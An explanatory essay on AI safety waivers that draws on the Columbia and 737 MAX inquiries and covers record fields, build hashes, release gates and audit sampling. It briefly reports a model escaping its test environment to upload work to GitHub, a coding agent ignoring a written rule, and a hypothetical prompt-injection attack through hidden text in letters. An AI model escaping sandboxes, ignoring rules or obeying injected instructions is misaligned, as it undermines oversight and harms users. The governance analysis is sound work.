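The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. By then the shuttle programme was tracking 5,396 hazards, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). For 4,222 of them, a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, or over 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years.

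*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that the newspaper Florida Today had a lower count of 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems, twice as many as when Challenger was lost. The two counts probably used different definitions, but either is more waivers than any manager could keep in mind. The programme's database made this worse, because only its most expert users could search the waiver section effectively.

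The lack of review is stronger evidence of a problem than the number of waivers. NASA could not know which waivers were still justified if nobody had looked at them for a decade. A 1988 study had already warned that NASA had few consistent criteria for approving waivers, and that the written justifications seemed biased towards proving a design safe. But a large number of waivers does not prove that any of them was wrong. NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, and some spacecraft parts cannot have a backup. A member of the investigation board told Time magazine that many of the waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some.

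NASA had accepted foam strikes mainly through its reviews before each flight, where managers came to treat them as a maintenance issue, and the board did not blame the Columbia accident on one old waiver. After foam hit a booster in 2002, managers at the next review repeated earlier reasons for thinking that foam was harmless. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission management team looked up these reasons, which NASA had relied on to keep flying, and called them "lousy".

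Engineers also used an old computer model, Crater, outside its limits to estimate the damage to Columbia. The piece of foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Engineers mentioned the mismatch at the bottom of a presentation slide whose title suggested that the test data were reassuring.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended creating an independent engineering authority with the sole power to grant waivers of technical standards. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told the journalist Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

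The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Otherwise, a programme could avoid asking for a waiver by deciding that nothing unusual had happened, much as an AI developer can decide that its own rule does not apply. The board took the US Navy's submarine safety programme as a model. To adapt a requirement, managers in that programme needed approval from both the organisation with final authority over technical requirements and a separate one that checked compliance.

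NASA later removed many outdated waivers. Wayne Hale, then deputy manager of the shuttle programme, said the remaining waivers would keep managers' attention on real problems.

### The 737 MAX as a modified older aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Boeing had added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s despite the different size and position of its engines, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certified the aircraft. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected a single faulty sensor had triggered MCAS by wrongly indicating a stall.

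#### How MCAS changed

The FAA asked a team that included experts from nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) says Boeing designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then modified it to work at low speed too, where it would counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. The team's chair wrote that MCAS had gone from a "relatively benign system" to a "much more aggressive" one, and that Boeing and the FAA had failed to address the possible consequences. An assessment of the first version could not show that the second was safe, even though both had the same name and purpose.

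The FAA knew too little about MCAS to notice the difference. It had only "limited involvement" in overseeing the function and was not adequately aware of how it worked, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel also found Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots.

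After the first crash, FAA staff concluded that Boeing's information had been too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to fully understand MCAS or its effect on other systems. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that managers were still reviewing these findings when the second aircraft crashed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing's own chief project engineer for the aircraft had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

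#### Why the review was narrow

In March 2017 the FAA approved Boeing's MAX as the twelfth variant of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. It did this by amending the existing certificate, so Boeing did not have to certify the MAX as a new design. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts those changes affect, meet the applicable standards, but it does not have to reassess the rest. Some of the standards that applied to the MAX dated from 1967.

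The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule and that it worked for separate changes. But the rule did not deal adequately with the combined effect of many changes, how systems interact or how pilots respond. The team recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew.

Delegation narrowed the review further. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and the panel found signs that the company had put "undue pressures" on some of them, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers or technical project managers. Delegation is hard to avoid because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but it works only if those employees can report a problem to the regulator without fearing for their jobs,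 and if the regulator has enough experts to understand what they report. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA oversight of these employees was still weak.

According to Insurance Journal (2021), the inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Democratic staff wrote in the House report that the crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The international panel was less harsh, but it also warned that meeting every rule does not ensure safety when systems interact in ways the rules' writers did not foresee.

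#### Flying on after the first crash

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the MAX fleet, or one every two or three years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with the fault. In effect, this was a temporary waiver that relied on the pilots' response as the compensating measure.

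At the estimated rate, the chance of another crash within three months was about one in ten. The second aircraft crashed in roughly that time. The estimate was probably too low, though the crash could have been bad luck. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later advised designers to remove hazards where they can and to rely as little as possible on pilots to correct them.

### Which findings apply to AI

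The inquiries studied disasters, so they cannot show how often an old waiver leads to one. NASA flew for years with thousands of waivers, most of which never caused an accident. The reports do give detailed evidence of how people and records fail, and much of it does not depend on the technology.

The finding about who grants waivers applies most directly to AI. Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready and could also lift the constraint on launching them. M-25-21 similarly lets a US agency excuse itself from a safety practice, which the Columbia board would probably have objected to. An AI company that lets its head of product waive safety tests has the same problem.

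The change to the leak test also shows that a waiver can become unsafe when something around the waived item changes. Suppose a company skips a test for dangerous chemistry advice because a separate filter blocks such questions. If another team later loosens the filter to reduce complaints, the reason for the waiver is gone even though the model hasn't changed. That team may not know that a waiver depended on its filter.

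The 737 MAX findings show the risk of judging a new version by an old one's assessment. They apply even more strongly to AI. The Changed Product Rule depends on engineers being able to tell which parts of an aircraft a change affects, which was already difficult with MCAS. Retraining a model may affect its behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to alter, so there may be no part that the developer can safely leave out of a new review. Small changes can also add up, as they can under the EU's rule for comparing models.

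NASA's method of recording critical items is harder to copy. Its engineers listed the shuttle's parts and worked out what would happen if each one failed. A waiver could therefore name a part and the rule it broke, and investigators could later count the waivers. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of this analysis. They can record that a model failed to carry out a cyberattack in a test, but usually cannot identify the part of the model that would have to change for it to succeed. This makes it much harder to know which updates would invalidate a waiver. Even with NASA's more precise system, staff listed the booster joint incorrectly for three years.

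The timescales also differ greatly. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012 and received approval almost five years later. AI developers may update a model every few weeks, so a waiver that names only the product could cover a dozen versions within a year. After a few months, it could be as outdated as the waivers in NASA's ten-year backlog. An expiry date alone would not solve this, because the model might change the day after someone signed the waiver.

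Unlike NASA, AI developers can run the same tests on every new version, often overnight, and withdraw a faulty model that runs on their own servers. An AI company therefore has less excuse for leaving a waiver unreviewed. But repeated tests are useful only within the range they cover. A cyber test made up of short exercises may be a poor guide to a model that can work for days, just as Crater was a poor guide to such a large piece of foam.

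Past use is also better evidence for AI than it was for the shuttle, at least for common faults. If a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 conversations, the mistake will occur about ten times in a million, and a company that monitors those conversations has a good chance of noticing. But a million ordinary conversations are little evidence of what a skilled attacker could get the chatbot to do.

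## What a waiver record has to state

NASA's 1983 waiver for the shuttle's booster joint left out the programme manager's assumption about the backup seal, so later readers could not check whether that assumption still held. A good record lets someone who wasn't involved in the decision, such as an auditor, a customer or a new engineer, work out whether the waiver covers a particular deployment.

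### The fields

The fields below work for partial approvals as well as waivers. Some rules already require some of them. For example, M-25-21 requires a written determination from US federal agencies.

| Field | What to write | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | An identifier that fits only one build | A retrained model goes out under the old name |
| Features and tools | Everything the system can do or connect to | Someone adds a tool and assumes the waiver includes it |
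| Requirements | The one waived and those still in force | A reader thinks the system is excused from every test |
| Users and places | Who may use it, where, and how many people | A staff trial grows into a public launch |
| Reason and evidence | Why the approver agreed, with test results | The reason disappears and nobody notices |
| Compensating measures | Each safeguard and who maintains it | Another team removes a safeguard that the waiver depends on |
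| Approver | A name, a role and the source of the authority | Staff act on a clearance that nobody with authority gave |
| Start and end dates | Both, even if the period is long | The waiver stays in use for years without review |
| Events that end it early | Changes or incidents that someone can observe | The system changes the day after the approver signs, and staff wait for the end date |
| Not covered | Uses that the approver refused, postponed or did not consider | A reader takes silence for permission |

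A developer should name the stage of release under "users and places". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in closed test environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It relies more on isolation during research and more on the model's good behaviour later, so approval for one stage is weak evidence that the model is safe at another.

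The evidence has to be specific enough for someone to check. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had taken about an hour to find a way out of its test environment so it could upload work to the code-sharing site GitHub. The company paused internal use of the model and restored it weeks later with new monitoring. OpenAI had replayed some of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. An Alignment Forum post, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, objects that OpenAI made this decision against a standard it had never really formalised. To check the decision, an outsider would need to know what share of the misaligned actions the safeguards had to catch and what share they caught.

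The "not covered" field is logically redundant, because a waiver applies only within its scope. But it helps hurried readers, and it can show whether the approver refused a use or nobody raised it.

### One decision written in two ways

A hypothetical insurance company uses an assistant called Quill to summarise the letters that customers send with their claims. Its safety framework requires outside specialists to test whether instructions hidden in a letter can hijack the model. White text on a white page might, for example, tell the model to describe a claim as urgent. The head of safety waives the outside test, and a colleague writes this down:

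> Quill: injection test waived for the pilot. Low risk, safeguards in place. Approved by Safety in March.

A precise record of the same decision would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Quill 2.3, with one fingerprint for the model's weights and another for its configuration file |
| Features and tools | Summarises uploaded letters; no web access, email or link to the payment system |
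| Requirement waived | Outside test for hidden instructions |
| Still in force | All other requirements, including the privacy review and accuracy test |
| Users and places | Up to 200 claims staff in France and Belgium |
| Reason and evidence | Quill can only show text to staff. In an internal test, hidden instructions altered 6 of 500 summaries |
| Compensating measures | The IT team maintains a filter that strips hidden text. Staff read the original letter before deciding a claim |
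| Approver | The head of safety, by name, under the company's safety framework |
| Period | 9 March to 8 September |
| Ends early if | Anyone changes the weights, configuration or filter, or a hidden instruction affects a payment |
| Not covered | Use by customers (refused); use by other departments (not considered) |

In April the Brussels claims office wants to start using Quill. The precise record covers this, provided the total stays below 200 people. With the vague record, the office's manager cannot tell whether "the pilot" includes Brussels, so she either waits unnecessarily for an answer or goes ahead on a guess.

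In June, engineers retrain the model on old letters to make its summaries shorter, and release it under the same name. Anyone with the vague record would think the waiver still applied, but under the precise record it ended when the weights changed. The retrained model may follow hidden instructions more readily, and the internal test covered only the earlier version.

In July, before anyone has released the retrained model in Brussels, an engineer there switches off the hidden-text filter because it also deletes some footnotes. The weights, users and dates all still match the waiver. A reader of the vague record sees "safeguards in place" and cannot tell that this meant the filter. The precise record names the filter, so the engineer's change ends the waiver for Brussels too.

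Although every statement in the vague record was true in March, the record could therefore delay a deployment that the company had approved and make two unapproved deployments look approved.

### Identifying the model with a hash

Product names and version numbers are poor identifiers because a company can change a model without changing either. Dates are little better. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes Google as saying that some outside groups tested "a February 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro API model checkpoint". If Google saved several checkpoints that month, a reader can't tell which one the groups tested or whether Google released it to the public.

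A cryptographic hash is much more exact. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash either, so a company can give the hash to an auditor without revealing the model.

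Fine-tuning adjusts the weights and so changes the hash, but comparing two hashes shows only that the files differ, not by how much. Training that slightly improves a model's spelling changes the hash as completely as training that removes its refusal to help with weapons. Compressing the weights to run on cheaper hardware also changes the hash, although the model may behave almost identically.

A model's behaviour can also change while the hash of its main file stays the same. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the adjustments in a small extra file, called an adapter. The record therefore needs a hash of every file that the system loads.

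Model weights are only part of a system. Two deployments with identical weights can have different tools, filters and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). An operator can remove the filter that blocks dangerous answers without changing the weights. Configuration changes can also cause failures in conventional software. paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, attributes the worst outages of the past year to changes in configuration, data and automation rather than code. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, cite an older example, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike that affected 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

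A developer can deal with much of this by listing the prompt, tools and filters in a configuration file and hashing that too, as the insurance company did. This doesn't work for parts the developer doesn't control, because a supplier can alter a tool on its own servers without changing the configuration file that names it. The record has to describe what each of these parts may do, and someone has to check from time to time that the description is still true.

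A person who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers and cannot compute a hash of the files on the company's servers. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that no outsider can currently confirm that the system in public use is the one the testers examined. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers now normally use reproducible builds. Other people can repeat such a build and compare the hash of each component.

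### Filing hashes before internal use

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes using hashes to enforce a waiting period before internal use. Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and may already be using it to help build its successor. Under Wang's preferred rule, a developer could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after filing the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A legislature would set the number, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear.

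The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models, and a developer that wrongly treated its model as exempt would face a penalty. Developers could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. Wang considered blocking the training of later checkpoints too, but thought that developers would then submit fewer of them for testing.

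The proposal includes an emergency waiver. If, for example, a model is already causing damage and its developer has just trained a corrected model that could counter it, the auditor could authorise early use of that one named checkpoint, solely to respond to that incident. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision within a set time. The waiver is narrow because it fixes the version, the use and the approver, and requires prompt review by another body.

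The main difficulty is that any change to a model changes its hash, so the changed model counts as new. If a developer files a checkpoint on 1 June under a ten-day rule and corrects a fault by fine-tuning on 8 June, the faulty model becomes available on 11 June and the corrected one only on 18 June. Wang mentions the option of starting the period from a checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the final one. That would remove the delay, but someone would have to judge the similarity, which a hash does not measure.

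Filing shows only that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, not that the developer tested it or that employees weren't already using it. To establish that, the auditor would need logs of which files the company's machines had loaded.

Anthropic has since adopted a voluntary wait. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on more capable successors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety, security and alignment work are exempt, that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies, and that outsiders cannot audit the dates. Filing a hash when training ended would prevent Anthropic from quietly moving the start of the wait, but it would not settle the disagreement over what counts as safety work.

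### Making the release system check for a record

A written rule works only if people and software follow it. The author of the Tech Trenches article runs coding agents under written instructions, and one of them ignored a rule in capital letters and twice uploaded its changes anyway. Human reviewers are also reading less. paddo cites data on 22,000 developers in which the number of changes that went through with no review rose by 31.3%. So a company may prefer to build the check into the software that releases new versions. It could work like this:

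1. An engineer asks the system to release a set of files to a particular group of users.
2. The system computes the hashes of the weights and the configuration.
3. For every requirement that applies, it looks for either a test result or a waiver that lists those hashes, those users and today's date.
4. If anything is missing, it refuses the release and tells the engineer which field did not match.

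Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a simple gate of this kind. It stops a company from downloading most new releases from public software package libraries for seven days, in case they turn out to be malicious. In its first twelve days it blocked 71 downloads, about six a day, and those Jurković examined were normal. The gate can still be useful, because malicious packages are rare but one could do great harm. However, staff will mostly experience it as an obstacle and want a way round it.

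Many release systems provide an override. Google Cloud lets companies block releases at certain times, but an on-call engineer with the "Policy Overrider" role can "break glass" and release anyway, which may be necessary to repair an outage. Each override amounts to a waiver, so the system should require a reason and an end time and record both with the engineer's name.

Relying on tags is another weak point. GitLab's *Production Change Lock* describes a mechanism that halts releases for services with a particular tag, so it can miss a service with the wrong tag. A safety check should instead block anything it cannot match to a record.

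A release check cannot stop a model that reaches users by another route. A check on OpenAI's own releases would probably not have prevented the GPT-4 test in India, because Microsoft ran the search engine. The European Commission's Code of Practice asks developers to keep a secure register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. The register is meant to protect the weights from theft, but an auditor could also use it to look for copies outside the release system. Someone may also edit the prompt of a running system without starting a release, so the software has to compare live systems with their records regularly.

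A gate cannot check whether a waiver should have been granted, even if nobody bypasses the gate. If the approver writes "all tools" and "all users" in the record, every release of that build will pass.

### What the EU Code requires developers to record

Under the Code, developers of the most advanced models already have to provide much of this information. In a report to the AI Office, the developer must describe the versions on the market or in use and how their risks and safeguards differ. It must also include the system prompt, explain how it decided to proceed, and justify that decision. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which serve the same purpose as the events that end a waiver early. The developer has to keep its documentation of the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches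 the market.

The Code is less helpful for finding out whether a particular build was assessed. Each updated report needs a changelog, a date and a version number, but the number identifies the report, not the model, and the Code does not require a hash. Where the Code compares models, "model" means a single version, but in risk assessment it generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. The broader meaning makes sense for risk assessment because an attacker can choose the weakest version. But a finding that "the model" is acceptable does not identify the builds it covers, so a reader has to look for them elsewhere in the report.

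The list of versions may also come late. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days after it is due. The interim report must cover the reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risks, but it doesn't have to list the versions.

Developers must keep track of "key decisions" in their risk management, which would presumably include a decision to skip a test. They don't have to keep these records in one place and can wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. This saves paperwork, but someone who reconstructs a year-old decision from emails already knows how the release turned out and may write down a better reason than anyone gave at the time.

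### What reviewers found in published documents

Barrett and colleagues tried to establish the scope of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. Several basic points remained unclear:

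- Had the company used the argument when it decided to release the model?
- Did "AI model" mean the language model alone, or did it include tools, long-term memory and guardrails?
- Did "internal deployment" extend to the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees?
- What behaviour would show that the argument was no longer valid?

The reviewers considered the last point fundamental, because the argument relied on certain abilities being absent and developers deliberately improve some of them. The reviewers also had to define "severe harm" themselves.

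The document may have been exploratory research rather than the basis for a release, in which case Google DeepMind had less need to settle these points. Still, the reviewers found it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing advanced models, so less careful documents probably leave out more.

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues traced 74 claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card to 22 requirements. They had to infer the requirements because the card seldom linked claims to them. Twenty-nine of the claims concerned chemical and biological risks, while only one supported the requirement that the model be fair. A requirement about users' emotional dependency was a plan for future research, which no test of the model could show to be complete. Other requirements came from OpenAI's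 Preparedness Framework, so an auditor would have to read both documents.

The card also mainly covered two of the six models and configurations in the GPT-5 system, so readers could easily apply a claim to the wrong one. Collecting the claims took about ten hours of meetings over three weeks, on top of the researchers' reading. Another team might have inferred a different list of requirements. The people who ran OpenAI's tests could have recorded which rule each test served in much less time, and nobody would have had to infer it.

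### Is the detail worth the cost?

If a company releases a new build every week, relies on two waivers for each, and spends an hour on every record, it would spend 104 hours a year on records, or less than three working weeks. Software can fill in the hashes, tools and dates, so most of the hour would go on the reason, the evidence and the events that end the waiver. If the approver cannot explain these in an hour, the waiver probably needs more thought.

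Repeated approvals are a bigger problem. If each weekly build needs a new waiver because its hash has changed, the approver will soon start signing without reading, or write "version 2 and later" to avoid the work. It would be better for the record to state which changes are acceptable. The insurance company could extend the waiver to a retrained Quill if its tools and filter stayed the same and hidden instructions altered no more than 6 of the 500 test summaries. The release system could run the test and, if the build passes, add its hash to the record. The limit should stay at the original 6 so that small increases cannot add up from build to build.

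A waiver record that lists every setting will fail to match after trivial changes, and staff will get used to overriding the check. A reasonable test for including a detail is whether changing it could have altered the approver's decision. By that test, Quill's record would include its hidden-text filter but not its typeface.

Some details could also help an attacker, such as which test a company skipped and which filter it relies on instead. The record should still include them, but the risk is a good reason to publish only a summary and show the full record to auditors, who may need to examine only a sample.

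A company's lawyers may prefer vague records because precise ones make it easier to prove that the company exceeded its waiver. A regulator could remove this advantage by limiting each waiver to the tools, users and places it names, so that leaving any out would reduce what the company is allowed to do.

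## How auditors check whether an exemption stayed within its limits

Auditors have to compare the limits in a waiver record with the systems that are running. This works best if they look at the systems before the records.

### Listing what is running

An auditor who checks only whether the company kept to each waiver on file will miss every deployment that needed a waiver and never got one, such as the GPT-4 test in India.

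Suppose a software company has 40 waivers, each for one deployment. An auditor who starts with the waivers finds 38 in order and two still in use after their end dates. A second auditor starts by listing all the company's deployments and finds 230. Of these, 178 have met every requirement, 40 have waivers, and 12 have skipped a required test without a waiver. The first auditor missed those 12, and so found only two of the company's 14 problems.

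The auditor's list of deployments has to come from a source that the keepers of the waiver file don't control. Computing bills show where models are running, network logs show who is using them, and contracts show which customers have access. In a government agency, purchase records may reveal software missing from the public AI inventory. The auditor also needs a rule for counting deployments, such as counting each combination of build, configuration and user group separately. Under that rule, an assistant that can browse the web for staff but not for customers counts twice.

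The list should also include models that a company uses only internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine a developer's practices as a whole, because a model that never reaches the public can still cause harm. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component properly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole organisation.

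Auditors can use two independent lists of deployments to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose the company's bills list 200 deployments and its network logs list 180, with 150 on both. The logs include 150 of the 200 billed deployments, or 75%. If they include the same share of all deployments, the total is 180 divided by 0.75, or 240. The two lists together contain 230, so about ten deployments are probably on neither.

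This estimate assumes that being on one list makes a deployment no more likely to be on the other. But a model on an engineer's own computer may produce neither a bill nor any traffic on the company's network. If so, more than ten deployments are likely to be missing, and the auditor should also interview staff.

### Matching each deployment to its permissions

The auditor next checks that each deployment has a test result, an approval or a waiver for every requirement that applies to it. With 230 deployments and six requirements, that is up to 1,380 checks, although software can do most of them if the records are precise. Claims that a requirement does not apply also need evidence. Otherwise, a company could eliminate its waivers by reclassifying its systems, as some US agencies appear to have done.

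For this step, the auditor should read the original decision, as Helen Toner did at OpenAI, not just a summary or a tick on a release checklist. The auditor should also confirm that whoever made the decision had the authority to do so.

If a waiver exists, the auditor compares it with the deployment on all six dimensions of scope. The auditor should examine the live system as far as possible. For example, if an assistant is described as having no web access, the auditor can verify this by checking its configuration file and network traffic.

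Checking a single day can also mislead. If a waiver allows 200 users and the auditor counts 190 in September, the deployment looks compliant, even if 260 people used it during a busy week in June. The auditor therefore needs logs for the whole period. Germer (2026) makes a similar point about US legislation in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification.

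### Testing the conditions

A compensating measure can be documented but have no effect. If a waiver depends on a filter that removes hidden instructions from customers' letters, the auditor can send 100 test letters containing harmless hidden instructions through the live system and count how often the filter fails to remove them. If staff have to read 200 conversations a week, the auditor can check when they marked each one as read, since someone who marked all 200 within six minutes spent less than two seconds on each.

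To check whether a company kept to a waiver's time limit, the auditor compares the end date with the last day the system was in use, and searches the change logs and incident reports for any event that should have ended the waiver early. An extension signed in October for a waiver that ran out in August doesn't cover September, even if the company had good reasons to continue, because nobody with authority had agreed to them at the time.

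Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should also state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, because changes to a system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks of settings that change quickly.

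### Making some of the decisions again

The steps so far can show that a company stayed within a waiver, but not that the waiver was sensible. To check that, the auditor can choose some waivers at random and ask a second expert to decide each case from the evidence available when the company made its decision. The expert should not know the original decision or what happened afterwards. Knowing that a system later caused harm makes it easy to say the danger was obvious, while knowing that nothing went wrong may make the expert too forgiving.

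If the second expert would have refused four of 20 waivers, the company may still have been right to grant them, since competent people disagree about risk. But if it granted three of those four in the week before a launch, the auditor has good reason to ask whether the launch date influenced the decisions.

The auditor should also rerun some of the tests behind the waivers, and preferably add a different test of the same ability, because rerunning a poor test will probably give the same reassuring result. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

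### Reading all the waivers together

Waivers that are reasonable individually can be dangerous together. In one hypothetical case, one department of a company waives a test of its monitoring software because only ten trusted employees can use the model. Another department then waives the access controls because the monitoring software would catch any misuse. Each decision relies on the safeguard that the other has weakened, and an auditor who reads the two waivers months apart may not notice the conflict.

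Auditors who read the waivers together can see how many depend on the same safeguard. If 15 of them rely on one filter, a single change to it could invalidate all 15, so the team that maintains the filter should know which waivers depend on it. Auditors can also see whether the company waives a requirement for most of its releases, in which case the requirement is either badly written or not really in force. They should also check the waivers' ages across the whole set, because NASA had a backlog of unreviewed shuttle waivers that a reader of any one waiver would not have seen.

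### How many deployments to check

A company may have too many deployments for an auditor to examine them all closely. If the auditor picks some at random, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate the chance of finding a problem.

If a share *p* of deployments is out of scope and auditors sample *n* at random, each sampled deployment has a 1 − *p* chance of being in scope. The chance that all *n* are in scope is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one that is out of scope is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

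If 5% of the cases under an exemption are out of scope, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one of them. If only 1% are out of scope, the auditor needs a sample of 299 for the same chance.

| Share out of scope | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
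| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When the share is small, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the share. For a share of 0.01, that is 300.

If auditors sample 59 deployments and find all of them in scope, an out-of-scope rate of 5% or more is unlikely, because at that rate a sample with no violations would occur less than one time in 20. A company with 2,000 deployments could still have a few dozen out of scope and pass. Finding one out-of-scope deployment among the 59 proves that there is a problem but doesn't establish how large it is, since the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 9%.

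The figures depend on several assumptions:

- Every deployment is on the list. A sample from the waiver file can never include a deployment that has no waiver.
- Each one has the same chance of selection. If managers suggest which deployments to look at, the arithmetic no longer applies.
- The auditor recognises every out-of-scope deployment in the sample. An auditor who spots only 80% of them needs 74 checks instead of 59 at the 5% rate.
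- The company has many more deployments than the sample contains. With only 100 deployments, of which five are out of scope, 45 checks are enough, because each check leaves fewer places for the problems to be.

The arithmetic also treats all deployments as equally important. Suppose a company has 1,000 deployments, ten of which could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and one of those ten is out of scope. A random sample of 59 has only a 5.9% chance of including it. The auditor should check all ten, which is certain to include the out-of-scope one, and then take a random sample of 59 from the other 990, for a total of 69 checks. The results for the ten should stay out of any estimate of the error rate among the rest, because the auditor did not choose them at random.

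### Who can carry out such an audit now

Several kinds of auditor could do at least part of this work, with very different access.

| Auditor | What it can examine | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| A company's internal audit staff | Potentially all internal records and systems | Senior managers and the board |
| Outside reviewers hired voluntarily | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company, and the public if the company allows it |
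| The EU AI Office | Documents it requests and, if those are insufficient, the model itself | The European Commission, which can impose fines |
| A US inspector general | Records of one federal department or agency | The head of the agency and Congress |
| The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records of federal agencies | Congress |
| Auditors under the Illinois law, from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer, with redacted copies for the state and the public |

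Internal auditors check other departments' work and normally report to the board, not to the managers they are checking. They know the company's systems and can repeat their checks every month. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) presents internal audit as a way to meet Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice, which covers responsibility for managing systemic risks. According to the paper, internal audit should also strengthen the board's oversight. But internal auditors are employees, so a company that wants to convince outsiders will also need checks by someone it doesn't employ.

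The European Commission's power to enforce the Code's safety standards began only in August 2026. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies that have not signed the Code can expect more requests for information and model access because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. The Code requires outside evaluators for many new models, and they should get enough access to test a model thoroughly. They are not a substitute for auditors, though, because their task is to measure the model's risks, not to find out where else the company is running it.

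Inspectors general and the GAO are well placed to audit the waivers that US agencies grant themselves. They can read the full risk assessment behind a waiver, while the public gets a summary, and they can compare an agency's AI inventory with its purchase records. The Transportation Department's inspector general used this kind of access to produce detailed findings on the 737 MAX. After the April 2026 deadline for federal AI safeguards, though, reporters at FedScoop did much of the public checking, using agencies' published lists.

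### What twelve companies have promised

The most detailed comparison of what AI developers promise about auditing comes from the risk-management organisation SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that a framework does not mention the practice, 50% that it covers it moderately, and 100% that it meets the highest standard. One or two researchers scored each framework, and two others then reviewed every score.

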